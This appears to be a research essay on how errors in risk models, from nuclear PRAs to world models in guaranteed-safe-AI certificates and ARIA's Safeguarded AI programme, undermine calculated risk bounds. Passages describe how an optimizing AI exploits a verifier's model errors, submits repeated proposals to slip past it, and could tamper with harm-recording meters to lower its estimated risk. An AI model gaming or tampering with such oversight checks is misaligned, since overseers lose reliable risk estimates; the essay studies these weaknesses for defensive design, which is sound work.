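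The other explanation is that the accidents happened at plants, or from hazards, that the PRAs did not cover. The Three Mile Island accident happened before the NRC adopted PRA as a general policy, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from a light-water reactor. Many published estimates also cover only accidents that begin inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami does not show that they are wrong. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) lists such estimates for Surry (40 per million reactor-years) and Sequoyah (57) in the United States, and for Ringhals (20) in Sweden. Plants have also improved. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, so the historical average may be too high for a plant running today.

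These explanations are compatible, and the record is too short to tell how much each contributes. The second is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but a much weaker defence of using them as estimates of total risk, because people living near a plant are also exposed to the hazards that the PRA omits. Owners also improve their plants after an accident, so one can always say that the accident happened at a kind of plant that no longer exists. Even if this is true each time, it gives little assurance about the next accident.

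### What near-accidents add

Near-accidents are much more common than core damage. Analysts call a near-accident a precursor if it contains part of a sequence of events that could have damaged the core. In the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a programme to study precursors, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

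To score a precursor, an analyst sets the probability of the failures that occurred to 1 in a PRA and calculates the chance that core damage would have followed. In one example from Ayoub and colleagues, a plant loses one of its three auxiliary feedwater pumps for a month. This raises the estimated core damage frequency from 39 to 74 per million years, so over one month it adds about 3 in a million to the chance of core damage. In their other example, a plant loses grid power while one of its two diesel generators is out of service. The chance of core damage is then about 1.3 in 1,000, which makes this event roughly 450 times as serious as the pump failure. Analysts can add up such scores and divide by the reactor-years to estimate core damage frequency from many more events than three accidents.

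Precursors can also reveal what PRAs leave out. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events from around the world. Ayoub and colleagues used these records to add failures that PRAs typically omit, in which one cause, such as a bad procedure or a poor safety culture, affects several different systems. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million demands. Under the range that Ayoub and colleagues adopt, shared causes alone disable both between 2 and 200 times per 100 million demands.

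Ayoub and colleagues report very good agreement between their generic models and published PRAs. This is fair for pressurised-water reactors but less so for boiling-water reactors, where two of the three published averages they cite, 4.5 and 11 per million years, are below their 90% range of 18 to 43.

*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a large study of precursors, concluded that exogenous factors, meaning influences from outside the system, account for 95% of the risk. This supports the view that PRAs limited to internal accidents miss most of the danger. However, precursor scores are not fully independent of PRA, because analysts use a PRA to calculate how close each real event came to core damage. If that PRA omits tsunamis, it will give too low a score to a plant whose diesel generators are in the basement.

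### Surprises in groundwater models

Groundwater scientists have tried to estimate how often a model's basic structure turns out to be wrong. They need to know partly because water could carry radioactive material out of a waste repository. They start with a conceptual model, which describes features including which rock layers carry water and where the water enters and leaves. New drilling might then reveal fractures in rock they had assumed was solid.

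Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, calls it a "surprise" when new data invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. Based on evidence he describes as limited, he reports that surprises occurred in 20% to 30% of model analyses. This rate does not include ordinary errors in the numbers.

The figure depends on which cases one collects. It could be too high if scientists are more likely to publish a case history when a model fails dramatically. It could also be too low, because surprises emerge only when there are new data, and unchecked models may contain undiscovered errors. The figure is reasonable evidence that such failures are common, but it doesn't establish that one model in four is wrong in other fields.

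Fitting a model to existing data does not prevent surprises. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, used case histories from South Dakota, New Mexico and California to show that different models can fit the same observations. Bredehoeft recommends collecting as much data as possible by different methods and staying willing to change the model. He concludes that the choice of conceptual model is ultimately subjective. According to Voss's (2005) editorial on his article, he also argues that this creates an uncertainty that is difficult to quantify.

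### When the calculation may be wrong

If experts can be wrong about a model's basic structure this often, it is hard to know what to make of a calculated risk of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The total probability is:

total risk = (calculated risk × chance the argument is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance it is unsound)

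Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The possibility of an unsound argument adds 1/1,000 × 1/100 to the risk, which brings the total to about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated risk.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
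| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

When a calculated risk is already much smaller than the risk from a mistake in the calculation, making it a thousand times smaller barely changes the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to physics experiments and cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

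Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the chance that an argument is unsound. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious mistakes, because many mistakes never lead to a retraction, although physics may have fewer errors than medicine. Another way is to count the argument's steps. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven had about 30 steps and put one risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

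Records of similar models are a more direct source where they exist, and Bredehoeft's survey would suggest a flaw rate far above 1 in 1,000 for groundwater models. But a flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion. Five years after the Brookhaven collider began running, two researchers found that its safety argument had overlooked a selection effect. If such experiments usually destroyed planets, only people on planets that survived could study the evidence. The researchers corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

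The risk if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders we have very little idea what it is. A reasonable starting point is the risk one would have assumed without the argument. For reactors, the accident record gives a rough estimate. Sornette and colleagues cite a calculated core damage frequency of 2 per million reactor-years for a new plant in Finland. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this PRA is badly wrong and the plant is only as safe as the historical average of 200 per million. The total is then about 22 per million, 11 times the calculated figure. Engineers can also limit the damage from a wrong PRA by building a strong containment.

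Nothing like this record exists for a disaster that has never happened and has no known cause. If someone would have given the disaster a one in a billion chance without the argument, the possibility that the argument is flawed is no reason to raise that estimate, as the last row of the table shows. Ord and colleagues make the related point that dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could holding on to it, so the possibility gives no reason to choose either. Their argument is strongest when there is an independent reason to take the danger seriously.

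The chance of a mistake never reaches zero, but independent arguments for the same conclusion can make it much smaller. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the main example falls to about 1 in 90 million. But two arguments can share a mistake, just as two pumps can share a fault. If 5% of each argument's failures come from an assumption common to both, the total risk rises to about 1 in 2 million.

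## How errors in a world model affect a certificate for an AI's action

Ord and colleagues warn that a calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Their warning applies to a certificate for an AI's action, because the certificate states a calculated risk. Much of the argument behind that risk is in the world model and the safety specification, which people have to settle before a verifier can prove anything.

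### One action, from proposal to approval

An invented example shows where judgment is needed. An AI plans maintenance on an electricity grid. Three power lines supply a city, and any one can carry the whole load. The AI proposes switching off the first line for a day so a crew can repair it.

In the architecture that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the AI cannot operate the switches directly. Its proposed action first goes to the world model, which predicts what would happen. The model describes actions and the state of the grid in terms that someone chose beforehand. Those terms might cover which line is off and for how long, but not the crane that the crew will park under the second line.

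The world model takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Here it gives each of the other two lines a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that day and treats the failures as independent. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. Deciding which effects matter and assuming that the failures are independent are both judgments.

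The safety specification limits the chance of a blackout to 10 in a million per repair. Dalrymple and colleagues want such limits to reflect the risks a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Someone also has to define a blackout, for example by deciding whether a ten-second interruption counts.

The verifier multiplies the two probabilities, gets 1 in a million and issues a certificate. This step is the most mechanical because a short program can check a finished proof, but people still choose how strong a guarantee to demand. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proven bound and a proof short enough for people to read. They want at least level 8, where the verifier may still be testing the system but can calculate how much of its possible behaviour remains untested.

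The grid then carries out the approved action. If the verifier had rejected it, the AI could have proposed another. During the repair, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and can hand control to a simpler backup system if the two differ by more than a limit that engineers have to choose.

Now suppose 5% of each line's failures come from ice storms that bring down both lines. As with the two pumps, the real risk is about 51 in a million, five times the limit. The proof is still valid relative to the model, so rechecking it would not reveal the problem.

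### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the AI's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from sources such as the scientific literature |
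| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A sound abstraction is a simplified description that never rules out anything the detailed physics allows. A sound model of a power line might give only a range for its temperature, but the real temperature would always fall within it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current physics is completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also have to keep the system inside those domains. The researchers expect the computation to be immensely difficult and suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules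 and molecules as atoms.

Level 5 avoids model error by using no world model, so a verifier can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can prove, for example, that a program never orders all three lines off at once, but not that the city keeps its power. Even this narrower proof holds only if the computer works as designed, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

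They place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because a model written by hand may not follow from physics. One system can also mix levels. The grid's model might use well-tested physics for the current in the lines but an expert's estimate for the ice storms.

### Three ways to allow for a wrong model

Engineers can account for uncertainty about the world model in a certificate in several ways, and their choice of method can change the decision about a given repair.

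One option is to assign a probability to each candidate model. Suppose the independent model has a probability of 90% and the ice-storm model 10%. The average risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 51, or 6 in a million, so the repair passes. This is the logic-tree method from earthquake studies, and the result depends just as heavily on the assigned probabilities here.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the risk under the true model, which an average over candidate models does not give. Their system assigns each candidate a prior probability and updates it with data to get a posterior probability. It then searches for a plausible candidate that predicts a high risk.

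Their simplest result applies when the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source. The system picks the candidate model with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that model's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, though the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. In the grid example, the products are 0.9 in a million for the independent model and 5.1 in a million for the ice-storm model, so the system uses the ice-storm model's prediction of 51 in a million and refuses the repair.

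Another of their results drops the requirement for independent samples. The system ranks the candidates by posterior probability and keeps each one that satisfies:

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all higher-ranked candidates)

The highest prediction of harm among the candidates it keeps is the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step, provided that:

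α < δ × prior probability of the true model

Suppose each grid model had a prior of 50% and the designers want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. Then α has to be below 0.025. The ice-storm model, with a posterior of 10%, stays in the set and blocks the repair. If the lines fail independently, that model's posterior would fall below 2.5% after about 75 years of daily records without a double failure.

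These results hold only if the true model is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. The designers also need to know how far above zero that prior is to choose α. If a software fault can disconnect both lines and neither model includes it, the bound does not apply. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent samples, the posterior would concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth when the true model is missing. But closeness is measured across all the observations, and a rare blackout has little effect on the overall fit. A model can therefore predict thousands of ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about the blackout.

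Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action gives a random reward, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent does not know which of 1,024 possible reward rules applies. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each safety rule.

With α close to 1, the system rarely blocked an action and the agent often blew up. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. In between, it performed much like a plain average over the candidate rules. All 1,024 rules started out equally likely, so the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, at the very cautious end of the range. The true rule was always among the candidates, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

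A second way to handle model uncertainty is to require that the action be safe under every model in a set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for modelling human behaviour. They doubt anyone can build a model of it that is both understandable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. The world model would instead list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove the action safe under all of those behaviours. For the grid operator, the range might run from reconnecting the line within a minute to doing nothing all day.

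This method needs no weights, and works like a sensitivity study in which the action has to pass under every alternative model. If the set contains both the independent and ice-storm models, the verifier refuses the repair. Choosing the set is difficult, because very few actions will pass if it includes a model in which an operator switches off the wrong line, but the certificate won't cover that mistake if the model is left out. In the Halden simulator study, many analysts underestimated how often crews would fail at hard tasks, which is a reason to make the set wide.

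The third way is for the verifier to use one model and add an error allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. If the repair's risk under the model is 1 in a million and the allowance is 10 in a million, the actual risk could be as high as 11 in a million.

| Treatment of model uncertainty | Risk compared with the limit of 10 in a million | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model only | 1 | Approve |
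| Average, with 10% on the ice-storm model | 6 | Approve |
| Bengio and colleagues' bound, at 95% confidence | 51 | Refuse |
| Safe under both models | 51 | Refuse |
| Independent model plus an allowance of 10 in a million | 11 | Refuse |

### Adding up errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the error allowance in a footnote. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved that the AI will meet the specification for *n* steps relative to the model. Then:

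probability of meeting the specification in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 steps, this gives about 0.905, so an error that looks negligible at each step adds up to almost a 10% chance of failure.

The formula holds if, at every step, the chance of an error is at most ε given that the model has been right so far. It follows from multiplying the chances of getting through each step without an error. Independent errors satisfy this condition, but dependent errors can too.

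If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the formula can fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model contains a bug that will affect exactly one of the 10,000 steps, with every step equally likely. Each step then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error, but the chance of getting through all of them is 0.90, slightly below 0.905. A simpler bound always works:

probability of meeting the specification ≥ 1 − *n* × ε

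Here the simple bound gives exactly 0.90. It doesn't require errors to be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The two bounds are close when *n* × ε is small, but after 100,000 steps the footnote's formula gives 0.37 while the simple bound gives zero. If the proof allows some risk within the model, that risk has to be subtracted too.

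A structural error does not fit neatly into a per-step allowance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the lines share a weakness the model omits, and that this makes the model wrong at every step. Then ε has to be at least 1%, and over 10,000 steps the formula gives a number close to zero. That is a valid lower bound but a useless one, since there is a 99% chance that the weakness does not exist. It makes more sense to treat the structural error separately:

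probability of meeting the specification ≥ (1 − *s*) × (1 − ε)ⁿ

Here *s* is the chance of the structural error, and ε covers the remaining errors if the structure is right. With *s* at 1%, the result is about 0.896. Reducing ε to 1 in a billion raises it to almost 0.99, but no reduction in ε can raise it above 0.99.

The same error can also affect every copy of the system. This table compares 1,000 grids, each with a 1% chance of failure.

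| | Errors independent between grids | One error shared by all grids |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of grids that fail | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all fail | Practically zero | 1% |

If the errors were independent, the other operators would learn of the problem from the first few failures. A shared error could cause no failures until the weather that triggers it arrives, so the thousand clean records would be much weaker evidence than they appeared.

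Engineers also need evidence for ε. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 independent test steps without an error. Those steps must resemble the ones the AI will take in use, which won't be random if the AI is searching for something.

### Why a search tends to find the model's mistakes

Suppose the grid's AI considers 10,000 maintenance schedules, 1,000 of them safe and 9,000 dangerous. The verifier approves all the safe ones. Because of a mistake in the world model, it also approves 9 of the dangerous ones, or 1 in 1,000. If the AI chose at random among the 1,009 approved schedules, it would pick a dangerous one about 0.9% of the time.

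But the AI is looking for the cheapest schedule. If the model understates how hot an overloaded line gets, the 9 dangerous schedules may be cheap because they overload the lines. The AI would then choose one of them every time, even if it intended no harm and did not know that the model was wrong.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each dangerous proposal has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly passing, an AI that submits 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The verifier's error rate on a random sample of proposals can therefore be far lower than its error rate on the proposals the grid carries out.

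Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem for safety specifications, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it when a capable AI optimises against the stand-in. The same reasoning applies to world models, because the AI's proposals have to pass both. They recommend specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. That removes one incentive, but an AI that meets the safety limit can still be rewarded for cutting costs.

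Bengio and colleagues say that ensuring an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the system that estimates risk is an open problem. They also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. For example, one theory might predict when blackouts happen, and another might predict when the grid's meters record them. Both fit the data equally well while the meters work, so no amount of that data would show which theory the system should use. If the system used the second theory, an agent could lower the estimated risk by disabling a meter. Their cautious method can keep both theories in the set of candidates, and the system could then avoid tampering if it is harmful under the first theory.

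In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann suggests limiting the AI's choice by having the verifier require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which leaves it little room to hide anything in its choice. This would stop the grid's AI from searching through 1,009 approved schedules. But the solution would be unique only relative to the world model, so the single approved schedule could still be dangerous. Many practical problems also have more than one acceptable solution, and one commenter on Ammann's essay asked what share of economically valuable work could meet the requirement.

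### The argument over explicit assumptions

Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that a world model makes them explicit. This reply is partly persuasive, because a regulator can see that the grid model treats line failures as independent and object, but nobody can do the same with assumptions hidden in an AI's training data.

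They also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This part of the reply is weaker because an AI that wants to cause a blackout needs to predict what will happen along one path of its own choosing, while a certificate has to cover everything that could go wrong with an approved action. People may also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

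In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. But he would rather researchers worked directly on identifying which dangers matter and why.

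Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, for machines that make DNA. He understands it to require each machine to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that they had meant something much easier. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine could not make any others.

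Omohundro's version is far more practical, but its proof leaves out the biology. The board judges whether a sequence is dangerous, and the certificate covers only the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues' example is more ambitious because their AI would use a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit.

Ammann tries to make the ambitious version manageable. She argues that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface, rather than by simulating a whole body. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for the sake of caution. The check still depends on the model's structure, because a model that covers only whether viruses can enter cells would miss toxins, which Dalrymple and colleagues include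 in their specification.

Ammann's general answer to the critics is that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it is sound. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the actual temperature. She adds that monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors, and that the verifier may have to check only a short way ahead. It could prove that a backup controller can recover from wherever the system is after the next two steps, then repeat the proof as the system runs.

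Her answer convincingly rebuts the demand for a perfect model. But it does not remove model-form uncertainty, because someone still has to establish that "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is true. Monitoring also needs time to work. If one of the two working lines fails, the grid's backup controller may be able to reconnect the line under repair before the other fails, but it would not have time if an ice storm brought down both at once.

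Ammann therefore considers the framework best suited to fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or where safety depends on what particular individuals do. It is also meant for AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics, which a model based on known physics would leave out.

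In a reply to the essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates argue for the method's feasibility by pointing to closed, well-understood fields, but for its importance by pointing to the dangers of advanced AI. He called the idea of useful sound approximations "risible" and asked for a demonstration. He thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless if one really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But it is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". Another commenter, who works on the approach, also thought the word was misleading if the method is only one of several layers of protection. Someone else in the discussion thought it unfair to dismiss the work for lack of results less than a year after the framework paper, when many funded projects would serve as tests.

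### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Many of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in settings where safety matters. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for the programme's work on applications.

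ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems for the work. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

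ARIA then moved the applications towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It let existing projects finish. The team on one of them, about pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

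The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, and to return to physical systems as the tools mature. It is due to end in late 2027.

The thesis also addresses the critics' main concern. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need better ways to audit both. The tools are meant to handle both probabilities and unweighted sets of models. She suggests that for subjects with uncertain causes, such as climate and epidemics, verification may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct.

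By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Software is an easier place to start because its world model can be much smaller. It mainly has to describe what inputs a program can receive and what an attacker can do. Engineers can also test those assumptions by hiring people to attack the software. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

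ARIA is using the same combination. A funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £2 million to £3 million for a "red team" to attack software that other teams had proved secure. A red team is not bound by the proof's assumptions, so it may find an attack that is missing from the model. Engineers cannot test a certificate for a rare blackout this way, because they cannot produce an ice storm on demand.

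## Which engineering difficulties carry over to AI world models

The engineering record suggests four predictions about the world models used to certify AI. Separately written models will disagree mostly about structure. Reviewers will catch mistakes in what a model contains more often than they notice what it leaves out. Data will be scarcest for the worst harms. Proofs will fail because of false assumptions rather than faulty logic. Any of these predictions could be wrong. Most of the evidence so far comes from software, where AI already writes models, specifications and proofs, and where engineers can check a model by running the program it describes.

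### Separately written models will disagree mostly about structure

To test this prediction fairly, organisers would give several teams the same system and safety specification, have each team write its own world model, and compare the risks the teams calculate for the same actions. They would then give every team the same basic numbers and compare again. If most of the disagreement disappeared, the prediction would be wrong.

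The ASSURANCE exercise on the ammonia plant came close to this. On a logarithmic scale, fixing the basic facts removed about 82% of the spread for the 10-inch pipe but only about 6% for the truck's unloading arm.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on world models for AI. The nearest evidence comes from comparing AI-written models with the programs they describe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports results from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI systems write formal models of existing software. The leading systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on whether their models matched the real code.

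The mistakes the researchers describe are structural. One model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers, kept every vote it received, including outdated ones, whereas the real program replaces a computer's old vote with its new one. Better numerical estimates would not correct that error. In another case, the researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to model Etcd, a program that uses a general method called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd.

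The Etcd case is also a problem for the proposed test because several AI systems could all reproduce the same appendix and agree perfectly while being wrong about the program. Similarly, some of the Ispra teams' human-error estimates agreed because one method used the other's calibration.

Results are better on smaller tasks. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark. In such problems, the written task settles most of the structure. No written task does this for a model of a city's electricity supply, so someone has to decide whether to include ice storms and repair crews. The prediction therefore probably holds for large, open systems but not for small, closed ones.

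### Reviewers will catch mistakes more often than omissions

BEQUAR could not settle this question because its organisers had no list of known errors. A better experiment would plant equal numbers of false statements and omissions in a formal model, make them equally serious, and count how many of each the reviewers found. The prediction fails if reviewers find both at about the same rate.

The published evidence is only suggestive. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a program-verification tool. The specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. That figure combines omissions with other mistakes, so it doesn't show which kind is harder to catch. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break a program's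 unwritten rules. These bugs are harder to find because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best, so this kind of review may at least become inexpensive to run.

Some mistakes are hard to see even though they are on the page. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, in which researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator turned the step into a formal statement but declared that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A reviewer can read the declaration, but it looks routine. If errors like this are common, reviewers may miss mistakes that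 are on the page about as often as mistakes that aren't.

A model's omissions are much easier to find when there is an independent list to compare it with. A software library has such a list, because all its functions are in its code. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced AI-written proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Each proof is about a small test program that calls some of a library's functions. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) counted the functions in 29 of the libraries and found that the test programs used 22.1% of them on average. The figure was 58% for zlib, a widely used compression library, and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads the JSON data format.

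Lim and colleagues then had AI agents write broader test programs, which used 89.3% of the functions on average. The researchers left out two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a test program covering so many would be too large for anyone to review properly. Their count also does not cover the order in which a real program might call the functions. Still, it revealed a large omission with little effort. A reviewer of a grid model has no list of the ways a city can lose power comparable to a library's list of functions, and so has to rely on past blackouts and imagination.

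### Data will be thinnest for the worst harms

This prediction would fail for a use of AI in which engineers knew the rate of severe harm about as precisely as the rate of minor harm. This is possible if they can stage severe harm cheaply, for example by attacking a copy of a program on a spare computer. Otherwise, they usually have too few cases of severe harm to estimate its rate as precisely.

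Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that some worse event happens less than once in a billion miles, the car would need to drive about three billion miles without that event.

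Theory can make up for some of the missing data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good reason not to give up on models. But bridge engineers had many collapses to learn from, and nobody wants to learn from as many AI catastrophes.

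Some researchers have tried to apply PRA to AI anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a workbook in which assessors sample possible hazards by looking at different aspects of an AI system, trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards to estimate risks, and record their uncertainty and reasoning. The workbook makes an assessment easier to inspect, but it cannot supply failure records like those that reactor analysts have for pumps, and the sampled hazards may not include the worst ones. An obvious next step would be to have several teams assess the same AI system with the workbook and measure how much their answers differ, as the Ispra centre did with reactors.

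Estimates of the most extreme harm from AI can vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Months of organised debate did little to bring the groups together. Better questioning of experts had closed much of the gap between the Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies, but those experts had smaller earthquakes to study.

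### Proofs will fail at their assumptions

The conclusion of a valid proof can be false only if one of its assumptions is false, so this prediction needs a stricter version to be worth testing. The stricter version is that faults found in verified software should rarely be caused by the proof checker accepting an invalid proof.

The case for expecting this is strong. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker, a small program that people have verified, will reject it and make the AI try again. However, Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when people discuss new proofs in Lean, a widely used proof checker, they now consider that an AI may have exploited a bug in the checker.

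In a classic 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, meaning programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network and operating system, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most of the bugs were where predicted, although the two in the tools show that checking can also go wrong.

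A 2026 experiment gave a similar result for AI-written proofs. Ten AI agents had built a compression program, lean-zip, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, and told the agent to attack it. Over a weekend, the agent ran the program about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code.

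It did find two faults elsewhere. One was a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The other was a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could trigger either one. The main theorem also covers less than it might seem to, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

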